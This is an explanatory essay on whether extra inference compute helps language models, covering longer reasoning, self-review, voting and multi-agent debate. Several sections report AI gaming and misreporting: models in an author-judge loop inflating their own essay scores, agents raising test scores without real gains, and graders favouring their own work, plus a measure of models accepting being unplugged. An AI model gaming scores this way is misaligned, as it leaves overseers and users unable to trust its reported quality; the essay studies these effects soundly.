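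Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. When Opus 4 answered without thinking, it gave study hours reasonable weight. As it thought longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Plausible stories about why a tired student does badly are easy to make up, and longer thinking leaves more room for them. When the question included 8 or 16 real students with their grades, this shift largely disappeared.

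Gema and colleagues also used 200 logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines, for example, who lives in which house. Even the largest should take about 6,400 tokens when solved directly, and the models had 16,000 for reasoning. In the natural version, longer answers were less accurate for all three models the researchers examined closely. In the short answers, the models tended to work through the clues in order, while in the long ones they tried one hypothesis after another and questioned deductions they had already made, which can lead a model to abandon a right answer.

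However, the natural version can't show that length caused the errors. A model that gets stuck will write more while it looks for a solution, so longer answers would be worse even if extra thinking did no harm. The controlled version is better evidence, but its puzzle results were mixed. As Opus 4 thought longer, it improved, got worse and then recovered. The explanations also rely on the models' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how they reached their answers. The controlled results for counting and grades are harder to dismiss, at least for Opus 4.

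Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to elicit the problem, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their results show that inverse scaling exists, but not how common it is in ordinary use. The models they tested date from mid-2025, and newer ones may no longer behave in some of these ways.

Some evidence suggests that training can stop longer reasoning from reducing accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed as it reasoned for longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy fluctuated, with no clear benefit from length. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy climbed with length to 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, at a length of only 35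 to 40 tokens, or about two sentences. So longer reasoning had reduced accuracy because the models reasoned badly.

Longer thinking can also change a model's answers to questions that have no correct answer. Asked how it felt about being unplugged, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the idea in 60% of cases with little reasoning and 47% with a lot, while o3's figure rose from 72% to 76%. Gema and colleagues ran 15 safety-related tests on several models and found few clear trends, so this one could be partly due to chance. If it is real, a model's answers after little reasoning would be an imperfect guide to how it behaves after a lot, which matters for Christiano's hope of adding ability without adding harmful aims.

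### When the model has misread the picture

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to get every variant in a group right on repeated tries.

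Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text and symbols. Citing the technical report, Rojas (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. These shares partly reflect the choice of questions, because more than half include an image and each group of questions started from one that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

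The likely explanation is that a model turns a picture into numbers before it starts to reason, and can reason only about what those numbers contain. If they leave out the steam over one mug, a longer chain of thought can't recover it. Christiano's patternless table posed the same problem.

Results on harder visual tests fit this account. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models at their highest effort settings on tasks such as counting the separate regions of an image. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. The extra effort evidently wasn't enough for the models to do well, though these results don't measure how much it added.

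Tools that let a model inspect a picture again could supply the missing facts. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models such tools and let them run code to answer questions about scientific images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although the Claude model used its tools 3.6 times as often. Since these are different models, each might still have done worse if it had inspected the images less. But models often answered wrongly even after inspecting an image at length, so they can have access to the evidence and still misread it.

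### Which tasks reward deliberation

In an essay for Forethought, Ord suggests that extra inference helps most when a solution is objectively checkable, when people do better by working methodically, and when the task takes people a long time. A long proof has all three properties. Everything the model needs is in the statement or in what it already knows, each line makes the next one easier, and a false line often leads to a contradiction the model can detect.

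Counting two pieces of fruit takes one step, so further steps can only introduce something irrelevant. Predicting grades requires judging which factors matter, and nothing shows the model that its reasoning has drifted unless someone supplies real examples. In the coffee mug question, the missing fact is in the picture, so looking again would help more than further reasoning.

The logic puzzles complicate this, because they suit methodical work and have checkable answers, yet the longest attempts were often the worst. A checkable answer doesn't help a model that doesn't check it, or that doubts sound deductions as readily as faulty ones. Whether longer deliberation helps therefore also depends on how well the model can tell good steps from bad, which varies with training as well as with the task.

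This makes the benefit of thinking longer hardest to predict for questions without a checkable answer, such as whether a research idea is promising. A model can always produce more arguments for and against the idea, but may have no good way to tell which of them should change its conclusion. Ord's curves come from tests with answer keys, so we can't use them to predict how much a hundred times more thought would improve a model's judgement of a research idea.

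## Reviewing and revising one's own answers

A model can also revise an answer after finishing it. Usually the same model writes a draft, criticises it in response to a second prompt, and then revises it in light of the criticism. These steps can repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until the critic accepts the draft, which often happens in the first round. In tests for *ATLAS* (2026), a method of allocating inference compute, the critic accepted the first draft on most questions.

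### What a reviewer has to be good at

For revision to help, the model has to be better at judging answers than at producing them. If it can't tell its good drafts from its bad ones, it has no more reason to change one than another. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity, the *generation-verification gap*. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that a model f gives, such as the fraction that are right. A verifier g scores the answers, and we then give more weight to those with high scores, or simply discard those below a threshold. If we write f[g] for the reweighted answers, the gap is:

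gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

When f and g are the same model, the gap is the improvement from having the model filter its own answers. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative version, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. On review it rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. Of the 82 answers it accepts, 72 are right, which is 88%, a gap of about 8 points over the original 80%. But filtering leaves 18 questions with no answer. If the model instead has to replace each rejected answer with a different one, it turns 8 right answers into wrong ones. If it also corrects 3 of the 10 wrong answers it rejected, it ends with 75 right, five fewer than before the review, even though most of its rejections were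 justified.

More generally, let a be the fraction of answers that are right at first. If review repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones, accuracy changes by:

(1 − a)r − as

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly gains accuracy by revising only if the share of its wrong answers that it fixes is more than four times the share of its right ones that it makes wrong. At 95%, the ratio has to be more than nineteen, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to lose.

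To measure the gap, Song and colleagues had models from several open families write 128 answers to each question and then judge every answer themselves. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing, and with a suitable judging method, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point even for a model with 72 billion parameters, since a model that never learned a fact, such as who won a battle, can't recognise the correct answer either.

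More surprisingly, only the largest of four Qwen-2 models gained anything from filtering answers to small sudoku puzzles, even though checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits. Its accuracy rose from about 9% to 26%. So a particular model may be unable to check answers that are easy to check in principle. When one model checked another's answers, a given verifier helped a strong model less than a weak one, because the strong model's mistakes were harder to detect.

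### Sharpening what the model already knows

A model can improve by consulting only itself, which may seem odd. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model can't add to its information about the world by reprocessing what it already has. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that self-review makes "hidden knowledge" easier to reach, which they call *sharpening*. On this account, the model already has the information but needs more computation to use it.

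A sharpened model responds to each question x with the answer y that has the highest *self-reward*, which is any score computed from the original model alone. The simplest choice is log π(y | x), the log of the probability that the original model π assigns to the whole answer. This is easy to compute for a given answer, but finding the highest-scoring answer can be intractable because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

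For example, suppose a model starts a solution with algebra 60% of the time and is then equally likely to reach any of ten answers. The other 40% of the time it starts with a diagram, which leads to one particular answer nine times in ten. If the model picks the most likely continuation at every step, it starts with algebra and reaches an answer with a probability of only 6%. The usual answer from the diagram has a probability of 36%, and the model would find it by writing several complete solutions and comparing their probabilities.

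The researchers tested seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 answers and keeping the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This often worked better than picking the most likely token at every step. They also proved that the less often the original model produces the best-scoring answer, the more samples any method based on sampling needs. If the model would write that answer once in a million attempts, drawing 50 samples will almost never find it.

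Sharpening also assumes that the model's most confident answers tend to be its best. When a model has learned a common misconception, sharpening makes it wrong more consistently. However, "no new information" is a weaker limit than it sounds. A proof follows from axioms the model has already learned, so finding one adds no information in this technical sense, even if the proof is new to mathematicians.

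### From failed self-correction to trained self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that early reports of successful self-correction were misleading. Some earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 improved from 76% to 84% on school mathematics problems, and from 76% to 90% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Guessing would explain some of the multiple-choice gain, since a model that learns its choice is wrong can try another.

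Without the help, every model tested got worse. After two rounds of review, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89% on the mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 fell from 76% to 38% on the common-sense questions after a single round. The wrong options in that test often seem relevant, and asking the model to look for problems may have pushed it towards one of them. GPT-4 Turbo scored 84% on the common-sense questions without review, and between 74.5% and 81.5% after one review, depending on the wording of the prompt.

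They found another flaw in a constrained writing task, where the critic's prompt contained instructions that the writer's prompt left out. When they gave the writer those instructions at the start, its first drafts scored 82% and revision lowered the score to 75%, so the earlier gain had come from the added instructions.

Reviewing an answer can also raise a model's score by tidying the formatting. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes to an answer's content from repairs that only let an automatic marker read it. In one case, the large model Hy3 gained eight points on 200 school mathematics problems by reviewing its work, but it changed none of its answers on the problems where the marker could read both versions.

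Training can make self-correction work, at least in mathematics. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check its solutions to competition problems, and its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. It corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%. The prompt warned that there might be an error, which probably encouraged needless changes. When they trained the model to imitate examples of successful corrections, it either kept changing right answers to wrong ones or learned to change almost nothing.

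They then trained the model on pairs of its own attempts, with an extra reward when the second attempt improved on the first. The model didn't see the correct answers, but the reward depended on them. After training, review raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and changed right answers to wrong ones on only 1.4% of the problems. It must therefore have corrected wrong answers on about 5.8%, barely more than before, so the model had mainly learned to leave right answers alone.

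### What recent reasoning models do

Reasoning models often review their work without being told to, writing "wait" and going back over a step. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, found where each solution first reached an answer, and counted everything after that as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

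Kang and colleagues then trained two smaller models on solutions containing either one candidate answer or six, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on more reflection scored about four points higher, but nearly all of the gain was in their first answers. The examples of reflection apparently taught them to solve problems better, perhaps by showing several routes to each answer, but hardly improved their ability to correct mistakes. In a smaller analysis, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, all of them formatting errors. Another model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

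These counts leave out mistakes that a model catches before it reaches an answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the middle of models' reasoning and found that open models often corrected them as they continued, including models without special training in long reasoning. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers a theory consistent with this, in which reflection saves work if it locates the earliest wrong step, because the model can then go back to that point instead of starting again. In a small test on arithmetic and equations with one planted error, a small Qwen model sometimes identified the exact step and sometimes picked a later one. So models may correct themselves quite well as they work but add little by reviewing a finished answer, perhaps because the mistakes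 that remain are ones they can't detect.

Newer models can gain from reviewing finished work, but further reviews don't reliably add to the gains. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests judgement about research projects carried out by AI agents. Five models, including versions of GPT and Claude, answered the questions and then reconsidered their answers twice. They could read more of the project each time, but weren't told whether they had been right. Mean accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.3% after the second. The first review corrected 422 wrong answers but made 302 right answers wrong, while the second corrected 264 and made 305 wrong.

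Those figures imply about 2,500 answers in all. In the first review, the models therefore corrected roughly 28% of the wrong answers and spoiled 31% of the right ones. Accuracy rose because more answers were wrong than right to begin with. If accuracy had started at 80%, the same two rates would have lowered it by about 19 points.

Pressure to change an answer is especially harmful when the model has no new evidence. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model was told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It abandoned between 22% and 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Generating the criticism in a separate call doesn't solve this problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a second call that sees the same record adds another inference but no observation.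 A failed test would add an observation, although a faulty test can push successive revisions further from the right answer.

Larger projects leave more to improve. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models choose a dataset, analyse it and write a short paper. In some runs, the model then revised twice using a model's comments and a report on whether its code ran. In others, it had the same extra time but no feedback. Models other than the writer graded the results. Projects averaged 73% with feedback and 65% without. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94% with feedback, 93% without it, and 95% when it had all the time in one session. GPT-6 Luna reached 87% with feedback and 78% without. Opus 5.5, the strongest model, seems to have needed neither feedback nor separate revisions, but it could run its own code throughout,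 so it was not relying on introspection alone.

### When the score rises and the essay doesn't improve

Most of these experiments had an answer key, but a model revising an essay has only a judge's opinion to go on. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested what happens when the same model writes the essay and judges it. Reward hacking here means raising the judge's score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Nobody trained the models during the experiment, so any reward hacking had to arise within the conversation.

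The researchers took 23 human-written college application essays and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 act as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge marked the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall mark and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. For comparison, 23 people with a background in the humanities marked the essays using the same rubric. Three of them marked each version, and nobody marked two versions from the same series of revisions. A second copy of the judge, which they called the *offline* judge, also marked each version without seeing the conversation that had produced it.

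With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human marks fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar was the only category in which both kept rising. The offline judge's marks stayed close to the human marks, while the same grader inflated its marks after taking part in the revisions, so the inflation can't have come simply from using a language model as a grader.

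One of the published examples, an essay about a student who learned to lead a choral speaking team, shows how this could happen. The judge's feedback was that the essay needed more reflection on how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The author added two sentences saying that it had shaped the student's understanding of leadership and influenced their style, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. The next revision left the essay unchanged, but the mark for depth dropped from 9 to 8 and the mark for detail from 9 to 7. The judge had given a higher mark for a restatement of its own advice, and some of its marks were evidently noise.

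Pan and colleagues tested the effect of the shared conversation by varying how many earlier rounds the author and judge roles could each see. When both saw one earlier round, the judge's marks diverged from human marks, and when both saw three, they diverged more. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The unequal pairs had more context in total than the pair that saw one round each, so the amount of context can't explain the result. The divergence seems to depend on both roles having the same context.

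The researchers suggest that, as the shared history grows, the instructions that separate the roles make up a smaller share of what each one reads. Author and judge then misread the rubric in the same way, and the author makes the mistakes the judge is least likely to notice. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. With only 23 essays in each condition, the unequal pairs could also have a smaller effect that didn't reach statistical significance.

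GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem. Its marks were still too high, but the human marks rose in the later rounds instead of falling. This may mean that stronger models are less prone to it, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with human raters on 2026 models. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) provides the closest human evidence, with people rating documents after successive rounds of model edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits, but it inserted so much text that the meaning drifted and the ratings fell. GPT-4o's edits were less often correct but more cautious, and its documents improved more steadily. No model judge steered the edits, so these results show that repeated revision can lower human ratings, but not that a model judge would have missed the decline.

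Evidence of self-favouritism in newer judges is mixed. In Alexander's experiment, models marked their own final projects about nine points higher on average than other models did. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked its own 37 points higher, whereas Opus 5.5 marked its own 7 points lower. Alexander also planted seven faults, one at a time, in a good project, and only one, simulated data, lowered the marks substantially. A model revising for those graders would have had little reason to fix the other six.

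The problem also appears when the score is a measurement. In an early experiment in *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote programs to improve an easily computed test score. After 10 steps, 26.4% of the optimisations had raised the score without improving performance on the real task, and after 100 steps, 57.8% had. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent whose score rose after a change that repeated the judge's phrasing but altered nothing of substance.

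One possible remedy is to make the judge form its own view before relying on the answer it is reviewing. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge looking at a finished answer rates how plausible it looks. On school mathematics problems, a model told to rework the solution still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted about 1%, even though it could still see the other answer. The model could solve most of the problems, but seeing someone else's solution had kept it from doing so independently.

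Having the judge commit to its own answer first works when there is one right answer to compare with. A judge of application essays could write its own essay, but a difference between the two would not show that either was bad. For such tasks, Pan and colleagues' results suggest at least keeping the judge out of the author's conversation. They did this with the offline judge, and its scores stayed close to the human ones.

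## Consulting copies and other agents

Pan and colleagues' offline judge is an example of how consulting a copy can help even when the copy knows nothing new.

Agents that consult one another can pool independent guesses, exchange arguments or divide the work. A hospital that asks five doctors for a diagnosis and uses the most common answer is pooling guesses. If the doctors discuss the case before deciding, they are exchanging arguments. If one reads the scan while another takes the patient's history, they are dividing the work.

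### Pooling independent guesses

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much better a majority can be than its members. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p, however the others vote. The majority is then right with probability:

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. With 11 voters, the majority is right when at least 6 of them are. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, those figures drop to about 25% and 2%.

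Adding two voters to a group shows why 50% is the dividing line. They can change the result only if a single vote decided it and they both vote the other way. Counting only the deciding voter and the two newcomers, they correct a wrong result with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)², where p is each voter's chance of being right. At 60% these probabilities are 14.4% and 9.6%, so the larger group does better. At 40% they are reversed, so the larger group does worse.

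When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a vote among enough independent agents will almost certainly pick the right answer if each agent is more likely to give it than any other. With four options, and each agent ten percentage points more likely to give the right answer than the next most likely one, their guarantee applies only above 400 agents, though bounds of this kind usually overstate the number needed.

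### Why copies make the same mistakes

Voters can fail to be independent even if they never communicate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. Anything that influences several voters at once, such as a lying witness or a shared way of thinking, tends to make them right or wrong together. Copies of one model have the same training, receive the same question, and differ only in the random choice of words.

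Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time on average. On half of the questions, each sample is right 90% of the time. The other half contain a trap, and each sample is right only 30% of the time. A majority vote among 11 samples is right almost every time on the straightforward questions and about 8% of the time on the traps, which averages 54%. This is worse than the 60% accuracy of a single sample, and well below the 75% that Condorcet's formula gives when applied to the 60% average.

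The votes are independent within each half of this example, but the voters aren't competent on the traps. Over all the questions, the voters are competent but their votes aren't independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a fundamental tension and argues that realistic decisions almost never satisfy both of Condorcet's conditions.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the effect on rough numerical estimates. After subtracting a model's average error on each question, the researchers found that the remaining errors in separate samples were practically uncorrelated. Averaging many samples from one model therefore removes the random error but not the model's average error on that question. Different models also shared much of this average error, with a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence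 of extreme questions. In one test, averaging across 15 models left the shared error as large as before, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four.

A formula from survey statistics turns such correlations into an effective number of votes. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Eleven voters with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Even three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time would produce a right majority only 65% of the time, so most of the improvement from 60% to 75% is lost. Adding more voters can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly proves that the error of a group of equally correlated models levels off above zero as the group grows.

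Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best judge alone was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% together. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

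Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas independent errors would predict 99.99%. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. But people disagree about these sentences too, and human annotators' errors overlapped less, giving them 5.8 effective votes on the same dataset.

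### When a different model beats a copy

Consulting a different model helps if it fails on different questions, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

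*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that a method that ends by picking one of several models' answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine β, because two groups of models can have the same pairwise correlations and still differ in how often every model fails at once. Of 330 mathematics problems, 17 (5.2%) were missed by all 67 models, which came from 21 providers. Chen's best statistical estimate of β from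 the pairwise correlations was 2.3%. With only 17 such failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even the low end is above the estimate.

On a harder general test, the best of 15 models scored 85%, and combining them could have raised the score to at most 97%. It is hard to know which model to believe on each question. Voting selects the most common answer, which is wrong when most of the models have made the same mistake.

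A different model is also a poor consultant if it's much worse than the original. Chen cites earlier work in which combining several samples from the best available model often beat combining different models, but finds the opposite when the models are similar in quality. Copies are therefore sensible when the likely problem is a random slip, such as a dropped minus sign. When a model may have a systematic blind spot, it's better to consult a model that is about as good and tends to make different mistakes. If every model has the same blind spot, taking a measurement or checking the original document will help more than another opinion.

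### Exchanging arguments

A vote can't produce an answer that nobody proposed. Discussion might, and it might also let one agent with a good argument persuade four without one. In the usual set-up, *multi-agent debate*, each agent answers the question, reads the others' responses and revises its own. After a few rounds they vote. (The same word also names a method for supervising AI systems, in which models argue in front of a judge.)

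Choi and colleagues argue that most of the benefit comes from the vote. They model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. In each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it sees, including its own.

Suppose five identical agents start with 6 and 4. On average three of them answer correctly, so each agent moves to 9 counts out of 15, which is still 60%. If all five happen to be right, the belief rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7 out of 15, or 47%. Weighted by how often they occur, the rises and falls cancel. In general, with A counts at the start, N agents and a belief p in the right answer:

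expected new belief = (pA + pN) / (A + N) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Any one discussion may raise or lower an agent's chance of being right, but on average discussion does not change it.

The vote still helps because it pools the guesses, but it helps slightly less after the agents have talked. In the example, a vote among the five is right 68.3% of the time before discussion and 67.5% after one round. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the same chance mix of right and wrong guesses has now influenced all five, so their votes are no longer independent.

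The result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds if the agents are identical and all read one another. It also holds if each agent reads only its own last answer, so under this model rereading one's own work is also neutral. The condition can fail on some networks where agents read only some of the others, though accuracy stayed roughly flat in tests on one such network.

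A more questionable assumption is that agents only count answers. An agent can also read a colleague's algebra and find the mistake, and finding mistakes is the main reason to hold a discussion. The theorem therefore shows only that discussion adds nothing on average if agents can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Experiments have to determine how well models can do this.

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small Qwen model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. A single copy averaged 72%. Five copies that all read one another's answers reached 74% after two rounds of discussion, then fell to about 71% after five. A plain vote with no discussion reached 77%. With a small Llama model, a single copy averaged 62%, discussion reached 69% after two rounds and 68% after five, and the vote reached 72%. The average accuracy of the individual agents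 stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

The Qwen result depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. On the other six tests, both methods averaged about 73%. These results suggest that discussion added little to a vote among these models, but not that it usually does harm.

The researchers also tried a version in which any agent that gave the right answer had to keep it. After five rounds, the Qwen average rose to about 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary discussion. Nobody could use this method in practice because it requires the answer key, but it indicates how much better discussion could work if agents were better at recognising a right answer and keeping it.

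### When exchange does help

Discussion has a clear advantage when the agents know different things. If one knows that a train leaves at nine and another knows that the journey takes two hours, neither can work out the arrival time alone and pooling their guesses is useless, but a single message lets them work it out. Copies of one model know the same things unless someone gives them different documents, tools or parts of the task.

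Agents with the same information can also gain from debate if they give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a step to the counting model in which each agent privately critiques what it has read. If training makes these critiques favour the truth, belief in the right answer tends to rise. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside an earlier theorem by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote. The two theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions about how agents learn from one another.

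Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the gain from discussion over a vote into measurable parts. Discussion helps when the group recovers a right answer that the majority had outvoted or finds one that nobody had proposed, and hurts when the group abandons a right answer that the vote had chosen. In one test, four slightly altered versions of the model Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions. Before discussion, at least one agent was right on 84.0% of them, but the vote was right on only 72.3%. A group that could always recognise a right answer among its members' initial answers would therefore have scored 11.7 percentage points higher than the vote.

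After five rounds and a final judgement, the group scored 76.3%, a gain of 4 points. By then, at least one agent was right on only 76.3% of the questions, the same share as the vote. Every correct minority that failed to persuade the others had given in, so further discussion among the same agents had no correct minority answers left to spread.

In a comparison with equal computing budgets, ordinary discussion beat a vote among 20 samples, by 74.8% to 71.6% for Qwen3-4B and by 60.1% to 58.2% for another small model. The Qwen lead falls from 3.2 points to less than one without a set of 60 questions on morality, where discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%.

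The better evidence that models respond to arguments comes from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who froze discussions at a point where the agents disagreed and changed only the messages that one agent saw. Three short messages in favour of the right answer raised that agent's accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% on average. An agent that simply follows the majority would improve in the same way, so they also showed the agent being tested reasoning with every mention of an answer removed. Correct reasoning moved it further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length did, which suggests that agents weren't only counting how many others supported each answer.

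Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, improved discussion by drawing ten answers and starting with the five that differed most. With a small Qwen model, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was correct from 79% to 91%. Selecting for difference discards information about which answer was most common, but on most tests the discussion that followed still beat a vote. Part of the gain may come from the extra samples, since the vote used only five.

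They also trained agents to attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer and to consider one another's confidence. They prove that belief in the right answer then rises on average if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model scored 33.5% with a vote and 36.1% with both changes. The gains are modest, and the training needed questions with known answers.

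Discussion also tended to help more on harder sets of questions, where the agents' first answers varied more. On easy questions the agents mostly agree at once, so they have few disagreements to resolve.

### Dividing the work

Pooling and discussion give every agent the whole question, while division of work gives each agent a part. Of these arrangements, only division of work lets a team take on a task too large for any one member. Christiano's tree of people, HCH, depends on this kind of consultation.

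Ought studied *factored cognition*, the idea of dividing work among people who each contribute a small piece while knowing little about the whole. It gathered data on how people break up tasks, partly hoping to produce public examples from which others, including AI systems, could learn to delegate.

Some tasks are easy to divide among copies. In Go, one copy can examine each possible move and pass the opponent's replies to further copies. Recognising a dog in a photograph is harder to divide, though people can describe the ears or the muzzle and ask about those separately. Translation is harder still, because fluent speakers often can't explain why one phrase sounds right. Christiano accepted that some steps might have to rest on a learned regularity that nobody can break down further.

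In a stronger version of HCH, Christiano gives the workers a memory they can all read and write. This may help with tasks that need a lot of accumulated knowledge, such as the relativity textbook. The workers might then build up the text in the shared memory, a little like ants in a colony. Yudkowsky's Chinese room objection would still apply.

One agent's mistake may not matter in a vote, but it can ruin the result when agents divide a task, as it can in a long chain of thought. If a job has ten parts and agents get each one right 90% of the time, the whole job comes out right only 35% of the time. Having three agents do each part and vote raises this to 75% if their mistakes are independent, but takes three times the work. The improvement is much smaller if the three are copies that misread the part in the same way.

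The weakest part of a multi-agent system can be the one that combines the contributions. Choi and colleagues tried a simple hierarchy in which all the agents worked on the same question and a central agent merged their responses into a new answer each round. On arithmetic, the Qwen team scored 43% after two rounds, against 76% when all the agents read one another's responses and 99% for a vote. On medical questions, the Qwen team did no worse under the central agent, but a Llama team's score fell from 79% to 69%. A likely explanation is that the other agents' work can't outweigh the central agent's mistakes.

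Giving agents different roles had mixed results. On school mathematics, a team assigned the roles of general assistant, mathematician, lawyer, economist and programmer scored 80% after two rounds of discussion and 94% with a vote. On medical questions, a team whose roles included doctor and psychologist scored 84% with discussion and 82% with a vote. Telling a model that it is a doctor may bring different parts of what it already knows into the discussion, though it doesn't give the model a doctor's knowledge.

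Another way to divide work is to send each question to the model best suited to it. Chen found that perfect assignment among 15 models would raise accuracy on a mixed set of questions from 92.3% to 96.7%. Four automatic assigners achieved almost none of this gain. One did considerably worse than always using the best model, and a language model given a description of each model's strengths sent every question to the same one. Chen attributes this to the difficulty of predicting from a question's wording which model will be right when good models disagree. Work is easier to divide when its parts are visibly different, as when one agent writes code and another runs the tests.

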